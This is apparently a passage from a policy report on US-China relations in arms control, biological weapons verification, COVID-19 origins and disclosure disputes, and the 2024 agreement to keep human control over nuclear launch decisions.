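That relationship also determined the outcome of the first official US-China talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. Sun Xiaobo, China's arms control chief, met US Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart in Washington on 6 November 2023. The United States sought modest ways to reduce risk and did not ask China to accept a ceiling. By May 2024, American officials were complaining that China had neither agreed to a second meeting nor given a substantive answer to their suggestions.

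In July 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that it was holding off on another round. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had damaged the political atmosphere for talks. Washington had approved a sale of about $360 million in attack drones and related missiles the month before. Lin said that China remained willing to talk if the United States respected its core interests. As of December 2026 there had been no second round, although Chinese and American officials met quietly during the year to discuss the American accusation of nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

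China's decision to leave the talks over US arms sales to Taiwan is the clearest recent case of linkage. The Chinese reasoning is that war over Taiwan is the most likely way for the two countries to reach a nuclear crisis, so a government that arms the island is adding to the danger it proposes to discuss. American officials see the same danger as the reason to keep talking. China also gave up little by protesting, since Washington wanted the talks more and they were already making no progress. The public record doesn't show whether Taiwan was the cause or a respectable reason for leaving talks that Beijing did not value.

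China continued to engage on some nuclear issues despite the suspension. In the same month, it submitted its working paper on no first use. Two months later it warned Washington about the missile test, and in November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In each case China either acted on its own terms or made a statement at the highest level. It suspended the regular meetings between officials, where Americans could have pressed for details about its forces.

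### After New START

The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no agreed limit on their own arsenals. This makes China's demand that they go first sound more reasonable. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, concluded instead that real arms control in this century is impossible without China. When Xi visited the United States in September, Trump called for three-way talks with Russia.

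On 15 October, China's embassy in Washington said that consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the conditions, above all by respecting China's key interests, according to Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026). A day later, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that China's forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was "unfair, unreasonable and impossible", in a translation of the remarks in Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). The two statements are compatible because consultations let governments explain their policies, whereas disarmament negotiations would be about giving up weapons.

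Trump pressed the idea again before he met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, which surprised many observers, according to *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026). In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the three presidents agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but they set no date, agenda or limit. They also repeated the January 2022 statement by the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

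What Trump and Xi said to each other about warhead numbers is less certain. That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, China asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons. Such a deal would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads and China with 620, reducing the ratio from six to one to less than three to one. It would also be the first numerical limit China has accepted. Trump is the only source for this exchange, and such a large demand may have been a polite refusal. After the summit, Trump said that Xi agreed with the concept of limits but that giving up half of 4,000 weapons was "hard to do", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026).

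Xi's published remarks called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons over time. The Arms Control Association noticed that they omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, because Mao Ning had restated the larger powers' special responsibility five weeks earlier and Xi, as host, had reasons to be brief. If the request for 2,000 warheads was real, China has kept its condition and specified a number.

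China did compromise on the forum by agreeing to discuss nuclear risks in a group of three outside the UN, although it has long insisted that arms control rules be made at the UN. Xi was the host and spoke of the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War. That made it easier for China to agree, because it could enter the dialogue as a founder of the postwar order rather than as the smallest of three nuclear powers. The dialogue also hasn't committed China to any rules so far.

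The agreement to talk is some evidence for Wu Riqiang's prediction. But Xi and Trump met repeatedly that same year, and better political relations, which Tong Zhao stresses, would explain the agreement at least as well. The next large American arms sale to Taiwan should help show which explanation is better.

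## Biological weapons: verification and codes of conduct for scientists

China calls for a binding biological weapons treaty with inspections, which the United States has refused since 2001. This reverses their usual roles. On nuclear weapons, Washington wants to count Chinese warheads, and Beijing refuses.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and China joined in 1984. It bans developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. It has 189 members, no inspectors and an annual budget of only about $2 million, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie. Members are supposed to file yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. By early December 2025, a record 117 had done so for that year. A government that suspects cheating can complain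 to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation.

### Why inspectors would struggle

The Biological Weapons Convention allows or bans work with biological agents depending on the purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and it would use the same fermenter for both. An inspector who finds the fermenter therefore has to work out what its owners intend. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason.

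Inspectors also cannot track biological agents by weighing and counting, which is how they track nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and checks that no such amount has gone missing. Bacteria multiply and die, so a missing gram means little. A culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours, so a cheat can keep a few vials and produce a stockpile when needed. Staff can also sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive.

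Both sides can cite historical evidence. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Iraq hid its programme from UN inspectors for four years after the 1991 Gulf War, although they had far greater powers than any treaty would grant. The inspectors eventually exposed it, partly by tracing imports of bacterial growth medium that Iraq's hospitals could not have used. Inspection can work if investigators have time and can compare many kinds of records, but brief site visits work badly.

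### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. The convention's members then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began work in Geneva in January 1995 on a protocol, or supplementary treaty. By 1999 the Ad Hoc Group had a long draft with articles on scientific exchange and a new international organisation, and annexes on declarations and investigations. Under the draft, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would routinely visit some of these, and a special investigation would follow if one member accused another.

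China supported a protocol in principle but tried to limit each of its intrusive parts. It was among the states that resisted routine visits to randomly selected facilities and preferred visits the host had agreed to. On investigations of suspect facilities, its position was much the same as in the test ban talks. It wanted the new organisation's executive council to vote to approve an investigation before any inspectors set out, and safeguards against frivolous accusations.

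China objected most forcefully to export controls. The Australia Group is an informal club of mostly Western states that coordinate restrictions on equipment and materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. China condemned such arrangements until the late 1990s and "vehemently" opposed this one, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. With Iran, Pakistan and others, it argued that members of a verified treaty should not face extra restrictions from a group in which they had no say. They could cite Article X of the convention, which promises members the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful use. Western governments replied that they could not give up the right to refuse sales they thought dangerous. Washington was particularly concerned about Iran. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told a senator about reports that Chinese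 firms had sent dual-use items to Iranian government bodies.

The United States was also trying to weaken the draft. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and American negotiators, like the Chinese, resisted random visits and wanted a vote before any investigation of a facility.

In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text that provided for a limited number of routine visits and left the Australia Group in place. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the whole approach. He said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and business secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. At a conference that December, the United States tried to end the group's mandate but failed. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*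 (2025) notes that the mandate still formally exists.

### Did Washington alone block verification?

Chinese officials have said for years that it did. The state broadcaster CGTN (2021) reported that in September 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called on the United States to give the world a clear explanation and urged members to restart the negotiations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China took an active part in the talks and regretted their failure.

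The Chinese claim is correct about July 2001. Only the United States formally rejected the protocol, and several other governments wanted to continue without American participation. The United States has also been the most consistent opponent of new talks since then.

This account of why there was no protocol to sign leaves out a good deal, including China's own part. In May 2001, two months before the American rejection, China joined Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka in a statement that the basis for negotiation was still the old draft, with all its unresolved disputes, and not the chairman's compromise. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks and was in Geneva at the time, has recalled that members were still far apart on many fundamental issues. If Mahley had said yes, China would have had to either accept the text or reopen the dispute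 over export controls, and nobody knows which it would have chosen.

Because the United States refused, China never had to make that choice, and it has since been able to support a protocol without giving anything up. The support may still be sincere. China already receives more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, and a biological protocol with the same rules for everyone would suit its stated principles. But its position is hard to judge while the American veto keeps it from being tested. In August 2025, some delegates suggested that members hold practice inspections. A Chinese offer to host one at a military medical laboratory would be much better evidence than another statement of support.

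### What each side accuses the other of

The US State Department has said in its compliance reports that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It lists ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, cholera and tularaemia among the agents China reportedly turned into weapons. It says nobody can confirm that China destroyed the programme, because China has never admitted to it. It also says that toxin research at military medical institutes has possible weapons uses. China says it has never had such weapons and points out that it files its yearly reports.

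The US government has published these conclusions but very little of the intelligence behind them. The best-known public testimony comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected in 1992. He wrote that Soviet analysts had linked two outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever in north-western China in the late 1980s to an accident at a weapons laboratory. His account is second-hand and unconfirmed. The State Department is more cautious about China than about Russia and North Korea, which it says have active programmes.

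Russia and China, in turn, make accusations about laboratories that the United States supports abroad. Since the 1990s the Pentagon has paid to secure dangerous pathogens in former Soviet republics and improve laboratories there. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia said that this work concealed a weapons programme, and it published contracts, letters and lists of pathogen samples. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United States had 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries and asked it to open them to inspection. The Pentagon answered that it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, all for public health.

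Russia's documents show American funding and dangerous pathogens, which Washington doesn't deny, but they don't show anyone making a weapon. Russia called a special meeting of the convention's members in September 2022. The members didn't agree on a finding, and Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A year later, according to SIPRI, Russia told the General Assembly that its questions "have remained unanswered so far".

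Chinese suspicion of American biodefence has some basis. In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, and it may have been, but they had not declared it. The American allegations about China's past are more specific and more plausible than the Russian ones about Ukraine, yet neither government has given outsiders enough information to settle the matter. Beijing argues that a protocol would allow inspectors to settle it. Inspectors could check a working laboratory in Ukraine or Maryland, but would find it much harder to establish what a Chinese institute did in 1987.

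### A code of conduct with Chinese and American authors

Chinese and American scientists agreed on a code of conduct for biologists while their governments were quarrelling over the origins of COVID-19. China had proposed a model code in 2015, according to Tianjin University, whose scholars drafted it. China and Pakistan submitted a version to the Biological Weapons Convention's 2016 review conference, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies, then rewrote the document with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They did most of the work in the first half of 2021, "in close liaison" with the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

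The ten principles of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines cover ethics, law, responsible conduct, respect for research subjects, the management of research, training, publication, public engagement, the duties of institutions, and international cooperation. Under the more demanding ones, scientists should look for possible misuse at every stage of a project and weigh the benefit of publishing a result against the harm it might enable. For example, a university that followed them would review an experiment to make a virus spread more easily both before the work began and before anyone published the method. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presents the guidelines as material that institutions can adapt.

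China and the United States could both back the guidelines because neither had to give anything up. The guidelines contain no accusations or export restrictions, and they don't require laboratories to open to foreigners. They are meant to prevent misuse "without hindering beneficial outcomes", which meets China's condition that safety must not hold back development. Beijing also gained prestige. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that it launched the guidelines in Geneva as it sought a larger role in global biosecurity, and the government's 2025 white paper lists them among the "public goods" that China provides. For the Americans, the advantage was that a code that began in China was more likely to reach Chinese laboratories than one written in the United States.

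A voluntary code cannot replace a treaty. It has no inspectors or penalties, and it will not stop a scientist whose government has ordered a weapon. It may help with researchers who are careless or who have never considered how others might use their results. Those dangers are real, but they are not what the two governments accuse each other of.

Political disputes have affected even this modest document. At the 2022 review conference, the United States argued for endorsing the guidelines. In December 2025 it said it could not endorse them unless the text also mentioned other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of the guidelines. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would retreat no further than "acknowledge".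 The ten principles had not changed, so the American reversal must have another cause. Rivalry with China is an obvious possible cause, but the US delegation also objected to language on gender balance and to money from donors outside the convention, which suggests a broader policy change in Washington.

### The proposal to verify with AI

The dispute over that sentence arose in a working group that the 2022 conference had created to strengthen the convention. Verification was back on the agenda for the first time in two decades. On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", an idea Russia called "brilliant". No American president had spoken so favourably of verification since the protocol collapsed.

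China responded politely. In October its ambassador, Shen Jian, called a verification mechanism the "most effective means" of ensuring compliance and said China welcomed concrete proposals, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He encouraged the working group to agree on measures "including possible legally binding ones". This was softer than the outright call for a binding protocol that the ministry published the same month. The November white paper repeats the call for a protocol, and its passage on biosecurity doesn't mention AI.

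Thomas DiNanno, who would accuse China of nuclear testing less than two months later, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December but gave few details. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a writer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, points out that DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper, so China had little to respond to.

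A more serious proposal would face objections that China has raised before. Guthrie asks whether a shared system would be trained on secret national data, and who would trust a finding when nobody could see how the system had reached it. If an accusation rested on an American AI model, China could make the same complaint it made about American intelligence in the test ban talks. Fluegel recommends selling the plan to Trump as a way to export American AI technology, which might well work in Washington but would give Beijing a good reason to refuse.

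The working group has meanwhile made progress without AI, though it missed its target of finishing in 2025. In February 2026, members broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted the new group to discuss only the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise of peaceful exchange. In August the Americans also questioned the words "legally-binding". By the end of that session, members had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5 per cent of the text, though none of it is final until they accept the whole text.

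Guthrie names Iran and Russia, not China or the United States, as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The group's last meeting runs for five days from 7 December 2026. If it succeeds, discussions about what to verify can begin, but delegates have pointed out that any new organisation would still be at least a decade away.

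## Disease outbreaks: from joint programmes to the dispute over COVID-19

Two coronaviruses that first appeared in China suggest that a shared threat isn't enough to make rivals cooperate, even on natural outbreaks, where nobody has to prove hostile intent as they would under the Biological Weapons Convention. SARS killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, none of them in the United States, and the Chinese and American disease-control agencies then worked closely together for more than a decade. COVID-19 had killed at least 1.22 million Americans by March 2025, according to *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, yet the two governments ended up accusing each other.

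### What the disease agencies built after SARS

SARS embarrassed the Chinese government in April 2003, when a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that officials had been hiding cases in Beijing. The leadership dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, then spent heavily on disease surveillance. In 2004 the Chinese National Influenza Center and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) signed an agreement to improve that surveillance.

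Shu, Song and colleagues (2019) describe the results in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*. Most of them worked for the two agencies, so they had reason to stress success, but their figures are specific. China's influenza network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014. China paid for most of this, including about $46 million in 2009. The Americans mainly supplied training and quality checks. Fifteen Chinese specialists trained in Atlanta for up to 18 months, and the programme helped to train more than 2,500 people in China. China gained standing as well as knowledge. In 2010 the Chinese centre became the sixth influenza centre of its kind under the World Health Organization (WHO), and it went on to train laboratory staff from neighbouring countries.

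The two sides also worked together on other diseases. In 2008 and 2009 they tested a system for tracking pneumonia in three cities, including one in Hubei, Wuhan's province, according to *ASM LabCap's contributions to disease surveillance and the International Health Regulations (2005)*. *Synergistic China–US Ecological Research is Essential for Global Emerging Infectious Disease Preparedness* describes how the US foreign aid agency worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology to look for dangerous viruses in wildlife.

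American advisers taught Chinese health officials how to speak to the public in an emergency. When they began, China's disease agency, China CDC, had only a two-person media team. By 2008 it was clear that the health ministry, not China CDC, spoke for the health sector in a crisis, according to *Progress in public health risk communication in China*. The Americans had built their closest ties with people who detected outbreaks but didn't decide what to announce.

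### The H7N9 outbreak of 2013

The arrangement worked well when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. The Chinese influenza centre reported the first case to WHO on 31 March 2013, within a week of receiving the specimen. It published a scientific description 11 days after confirming the case and sent the virus to laboratories abroad. American experts joined an international mission to Beijing and Shanghai in April. Two US epidemiologists helped design studies, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months learning new sequencing methods in Atlanta. The Americans had been equally open in 2009, when they shared the genetic sequence of the H1N1 pandemic virus and China used it to make test kits.

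However, H7N9 was an easier test than SARS or COVID-19. It seldom passed between people, and WHO didn't recommend travel or trade restrictions, so China had less to lose by being open. The first known patient had fallen ill on 19 February, almost six weeks before China reported to WHO. Sharing also deteriorated later. In August 2018 the New York Times reported that China had withheld H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year.

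### American cuts before 2020

Meanwhile, the US CDC cut its staff in China from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, according to *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020). In *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, Greenberg (2020) checked the agency's own numbers and found that it had eliminated all the American staff assigned to counter threats like the new coronavirus. One of them, an epidemiologist, had worked inside China CDC and advised its training programme for outbreak investigators. She left in July 2019, during the trade war, after learning that her post would end that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

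She might have heard about the Wuhan cases early. But she would have depended on what her hosts in Beijing knew and were allowed to tell her, and in December 2019 much of the information was still in Wuhan. The clearer effect of the cuts was that the US government lost a trusted colleague who could have asked questions once the news was out.

### What China disclosed, and when

Wuhan's authorities issued a public notice about unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and WHO's China office learned of the cases that day. The Chinese government says it began updating WHO regularly on 3 January, identified the virus on 8 January and submitted the genome on 12 January.

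In the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), WHO's scientific advisers on the origins of new diseases give a slightly different date for the genome. They say that the first full sequence became public on 11 January, and that partial and perhaps full sequences may have existed in December. The 11 January sequence came from Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, whose Australian colleague posted it online without official clearance. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Another Chinese scientist had sent a nearly complete sequence to an American government database on 28 December, according to records that a US House committee released in 2024. The database's staff asked for missing technical details, received none, and never published the sequence.

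The most damaging delay was in confirming that the virus passed between people, which China did not do publicly until 20 January. A week later, Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation from higher authorities before releasing information.

The International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005 after SARS, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. China can argue that it complied, but the 24 hours start only after the assessment, so a government that assesses slowly can still meet the deadline.

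WHO staff visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020. In February a larger mission, which included Americans, toured several Chinese cities to study the outbreak and the response, but not the origin. A year later, a mission of 17 Chinese and 17 international members studied the origin, on terms that China and WHO had agreed in July 2020. They judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not think they had examined that possibility thoroughly enough and proposed a second stage that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories. Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the proposal in July 2021.

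### How disclosure came to look like guilt

In January 2020 Donald Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for China's "transparency". The tone changed in March as infections rose in the United States. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. A few days later Trump began saying "Chinese virus", and said he was responding to that accusation. The Chinese white paper condemns Trump's phrase but omits Zhao's message.

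Both governments had reason to fear a full account. By admitting a delay, Chinese leaders would cast doubt on a political system that the Party presents as especially good at handling emergencies, and they might invite claims for damages. In March 2025 a federal court in Missouri ordered China to pay the state $24.49 billion, on a claim that it had hoarded protective equipment. China did not take part in the case and published its white paper less than eight weeks after the judgment. Trump faced an election in 2020 and told the journalist Bob Woodward in March of that year that he liked to play the virus down. Beijing argues that Washington blamed China to distract from its own failures. This is largely persuasive, but Beijing had much the same motive for accusing the US Army.

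The accusations have continued. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page, presents an accident in Wuhan as the true origin of COVID-19. In 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, accused Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US institute for infectious diseases, of funding the research that led to the leak, in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. U.S. Right to Know has long pressed for investigation of a possible leak, but its *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that the press release from Gabbard's office went further than the documents appeared to show. Fauci refused to answer questions at a Senate hearing that July, according to The Star's *Fauci refuses to answer questions at heated US Senate hearing* (2026). The American argument is therefore partly about American officials, which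 gives people in Washington their own reasons to release records selectively.

### What the evidence on the origin supports

The earliest known cases occurred in Wuhan in December 2019. About a third of the 174 patients identified from that month had a link to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals as well as seafood. The virus's closest known relatives came from bats in China and Laos, but they are too different to be its direct source. Nobody has established how the virus first infected people. WHO's advisers think an animal source best fits the available evidence, and they found no scientific support for deliberate engineering. Twenty-three of the 27 original advisers restated the case for an animal source in a 2026 *Nature* article, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

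China and the advisers published their main positions two months apart.

| Question | China's white paper, April 2025 | WHO's advisers, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work in China finished? | It "has ended" | It "remains unfinished" |
| The Huanan market | Infected people probably contaminated it; frozen imports may have brought the virus | It played a significant role in early spread; investigators still need to trace the animals sold there |
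| Frozen food as the source | Possible | No new supporting evidence since 2022 |
| Laboratory accident | "Extremely unlikely", citing the 2021 mission | Impossible to assess or rule out without more records |
| China's sharing of data | "Without reservation" | Important requests unmet |

According to WHO (2025), China has not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. Some data became available by accident in 2023. Sequences from samples taken at one Wuhan market in January 2020 appeared briefly on a shared database, and researchers in several countries downloaded them before access was restricted, according to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023). The sequences contained genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which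 can catch the virus. The Chinese government stresses that all 457 animal samples from the market tested negative, but sampling began only after officials had closed the market, and it missed many of the live animals most likely to carry the virus.

Missing records don't prove that a laboratory leaked the virus. China may be hiding an accident, or poor safety standards that had nothing to do with the pandemic, or it may object to foreign audits of any kind. Other governments have also withheld evidence. WHO asked the United States and Germany for information too, and Tedros said that WHO had not seen other governments' intelligence reports or the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China made a similar complaint about American intelligence during the test ban talks.

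China's own case for an American origin is weak. Its white paper cites two surveys of American blood samples. The first found antibodies in 106 of 7,389 samples (1.4 per cent) taken between mid-December 2019 and mid-January 2020, and the second found them in 9 of 24,079 samples (0.04 per cent) taken from January to March 2020. If the virus was spreading, the later survey should have found a higher rate, but its rate was almost forty times lower. The most likely explanation is that the first survey included many false positives. In the white paper, China also demands an explanation for the 2019 closure of the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The US CDC had halted work there over safety failures, including problems with waste water treatment, as American newspapers reported at the time.

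### Biology as national security

In February 2020 Xi called for making biosecurity part of the national security system. China adopted a biosecurity law that October, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. The law covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology, human genetic material and biological weapons. It describes biosecurity as an important part of national security and puts the Party's national security leadership in charge of it. Under the holistic security outlook, a disease sample can therefore be both a medical matter and a state asset.

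The law may improve reporting inside China, because it forbids anyone to conceal or delay reports of infectious disease and so gives local doctors a clearer duty to warn the central government. It does not give them more freedom to warn anyone else. It also gives designated government departments control over what the public hears about serious incidents, and it restricts foreign access to Chinese genetic material.

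The United States has moved in the same direction. In April 2025 its National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from databases that hold sensitive biomedical data.

### The pandemic agreement

WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. China supported it and promised WHO $500 million over five years. China could support the agreement without giving up much autonomy, because it gives WHO no power to send investigators into a country without the government's consent.

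The Trump administration had left the negotiations in January 2025, when it announced that the United States would withdraw from WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The administration argued that WHO had mishandled the pandemic and lacked independence from China. In July 2025 it also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations on sovereignty grounds. The complaint about China's influence has some basis, since WHO praised China's openness in early 2020 while WHO was still struggling to get data. But leaving reduced US influence over the organisation that keeps asking China for the missing records.

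The agreement is meant to improve the terms for countries that report outbreaks. Participating drug companies would offer WHO a fifth of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. In return, they would receive samples and sequences. Members left the details to an annex, which they had to adopt before any country could sign.

### What still works in 2026

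Medical exchange has lasted best in areas that have little to do with outbreaks. In September 2026 Peking Union Medical College Hospital and the China Medical Board, an American foundation, renewed their doctor-training agreement for five years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties, eye global health challenges* (2026). The US ambassador praised the hospital as an example of what the two countries can achieve together. Zeng Yixin, who had rejected the laboratory audits five years earlier, called for "practical and equal exchanges".

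American and Chinese health experts also met in Hangzhou in June for the eleventh round of an unofficial dialogue. They agreed that conditions for cooperation had worsened since the previous July, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026). Their main topics were new drugs, health data as a security concern, AI in health systems and heart disease, and did not include detecting the next pandemic.

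China still contributes to multilateral efforts. It sent two experts to Uganda in July to join an international group coordinating the response to Ebola, according to China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* (2026). The deployment alone is little evidence of whether Beijing would be quicker to report an outbreak in China.

### Who pays for an early warning

A government that reports an outbreak early can expect lost trade, travel bans and blame, while most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt report would prevent 100 units of harm worldwide, 10 of them in the reporting country, but that the country would lose 15 units in trade and reputation. It gains by staying silent, although the world as a whole would be 85 units better off if it reported. Now suppose there is an even chance that the secret gets out, and that the government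 would lose 20 units if it did. By staying silent it then loses 20 on average, 10 from disease and 10 from expected punishment, which is more than the 15 it would lose by reporting.

False alarms make the problem worse. If only one suspicious cluster in ten is dangerous, the average domestic benefit of reporting one falls from 10 units to 1, but trading partners may react to every report. Local officials face similar incentives when reporting to the central government. A government deciding whether to admit a laboratory accident or a serious AI failure would face them too.

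In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Such restrictions discourage reporting. Punishing concealment can offset that effect, but only if the penalty is for hiding an outbreak and not for having one. American demands that China pay for the pandemic blur that distinction, and so does Beijing's insistence that it did nothing wrong.

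## Human control over nuclear launch: the first AI commitment with the United States

In the first AI commitment between China and the United States, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to report an accident, admit an inspector or give up a weapon, so the commitment did not carry the risk of lost trade and blame that a government takes when it reports an outbreak early. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

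### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of people and machines between the first sign of an attack and an order to fire. Early in the chain, AI could search satellite and radar data for missile launches. It could then estimate where the missiles were heading, compare possible responses and recommend one. It could route orders around damaged communication links. It could also make the launch decision itself, the only use that Xi and Biden ruled out.

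A leader who makes the final decision still depends on the machines that supply the information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system checks 10,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly calls one of them an attack. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time. But if a real attack comes once in a thousand years, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every true one. A president who knows only that the system is almost never wrong could assume that any alarm is almost certainly real. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, which leaves little time to check.

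Nuclear warning is also a hard task for AI to learn, because there are few real examples to train it on. An enemy might tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. Officers under pressure may defer to a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

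Governments nonetheless see benefits in AI, because a system that detects launches sooner and more accurately would give leaders more time to think. The researcher Alice Saltini found that China, Russia and the United States all emphasise using AI to support commanders' decisions, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). China may have a particular reason to want better warning. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argued in *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) that Chinese experts worry especially about failing to notice an attack that could destroy their small force. The 2024 statement leaves China free to use AI to detect such an attack.

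### How China came to agree

China set out its general position on military AI in December 2021, in a paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons. China asked governments, especially those of major countries, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper contained no rule for nuclear command.

At a 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised more specifically to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. Another American official, Tarun Chhabra, said that summer that every country should sign up. China had told the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but experts consulted by GZERO Media said it avoided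 direct official statements about AI and nuclear weapons.

In September 2024 China attended a summit on military AI in Seoul with nearly 100 other countries but did not sign the final text, the "Blueprint for Action", according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (Fortune, 2024). Two months later Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima. The agreement followed "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS.

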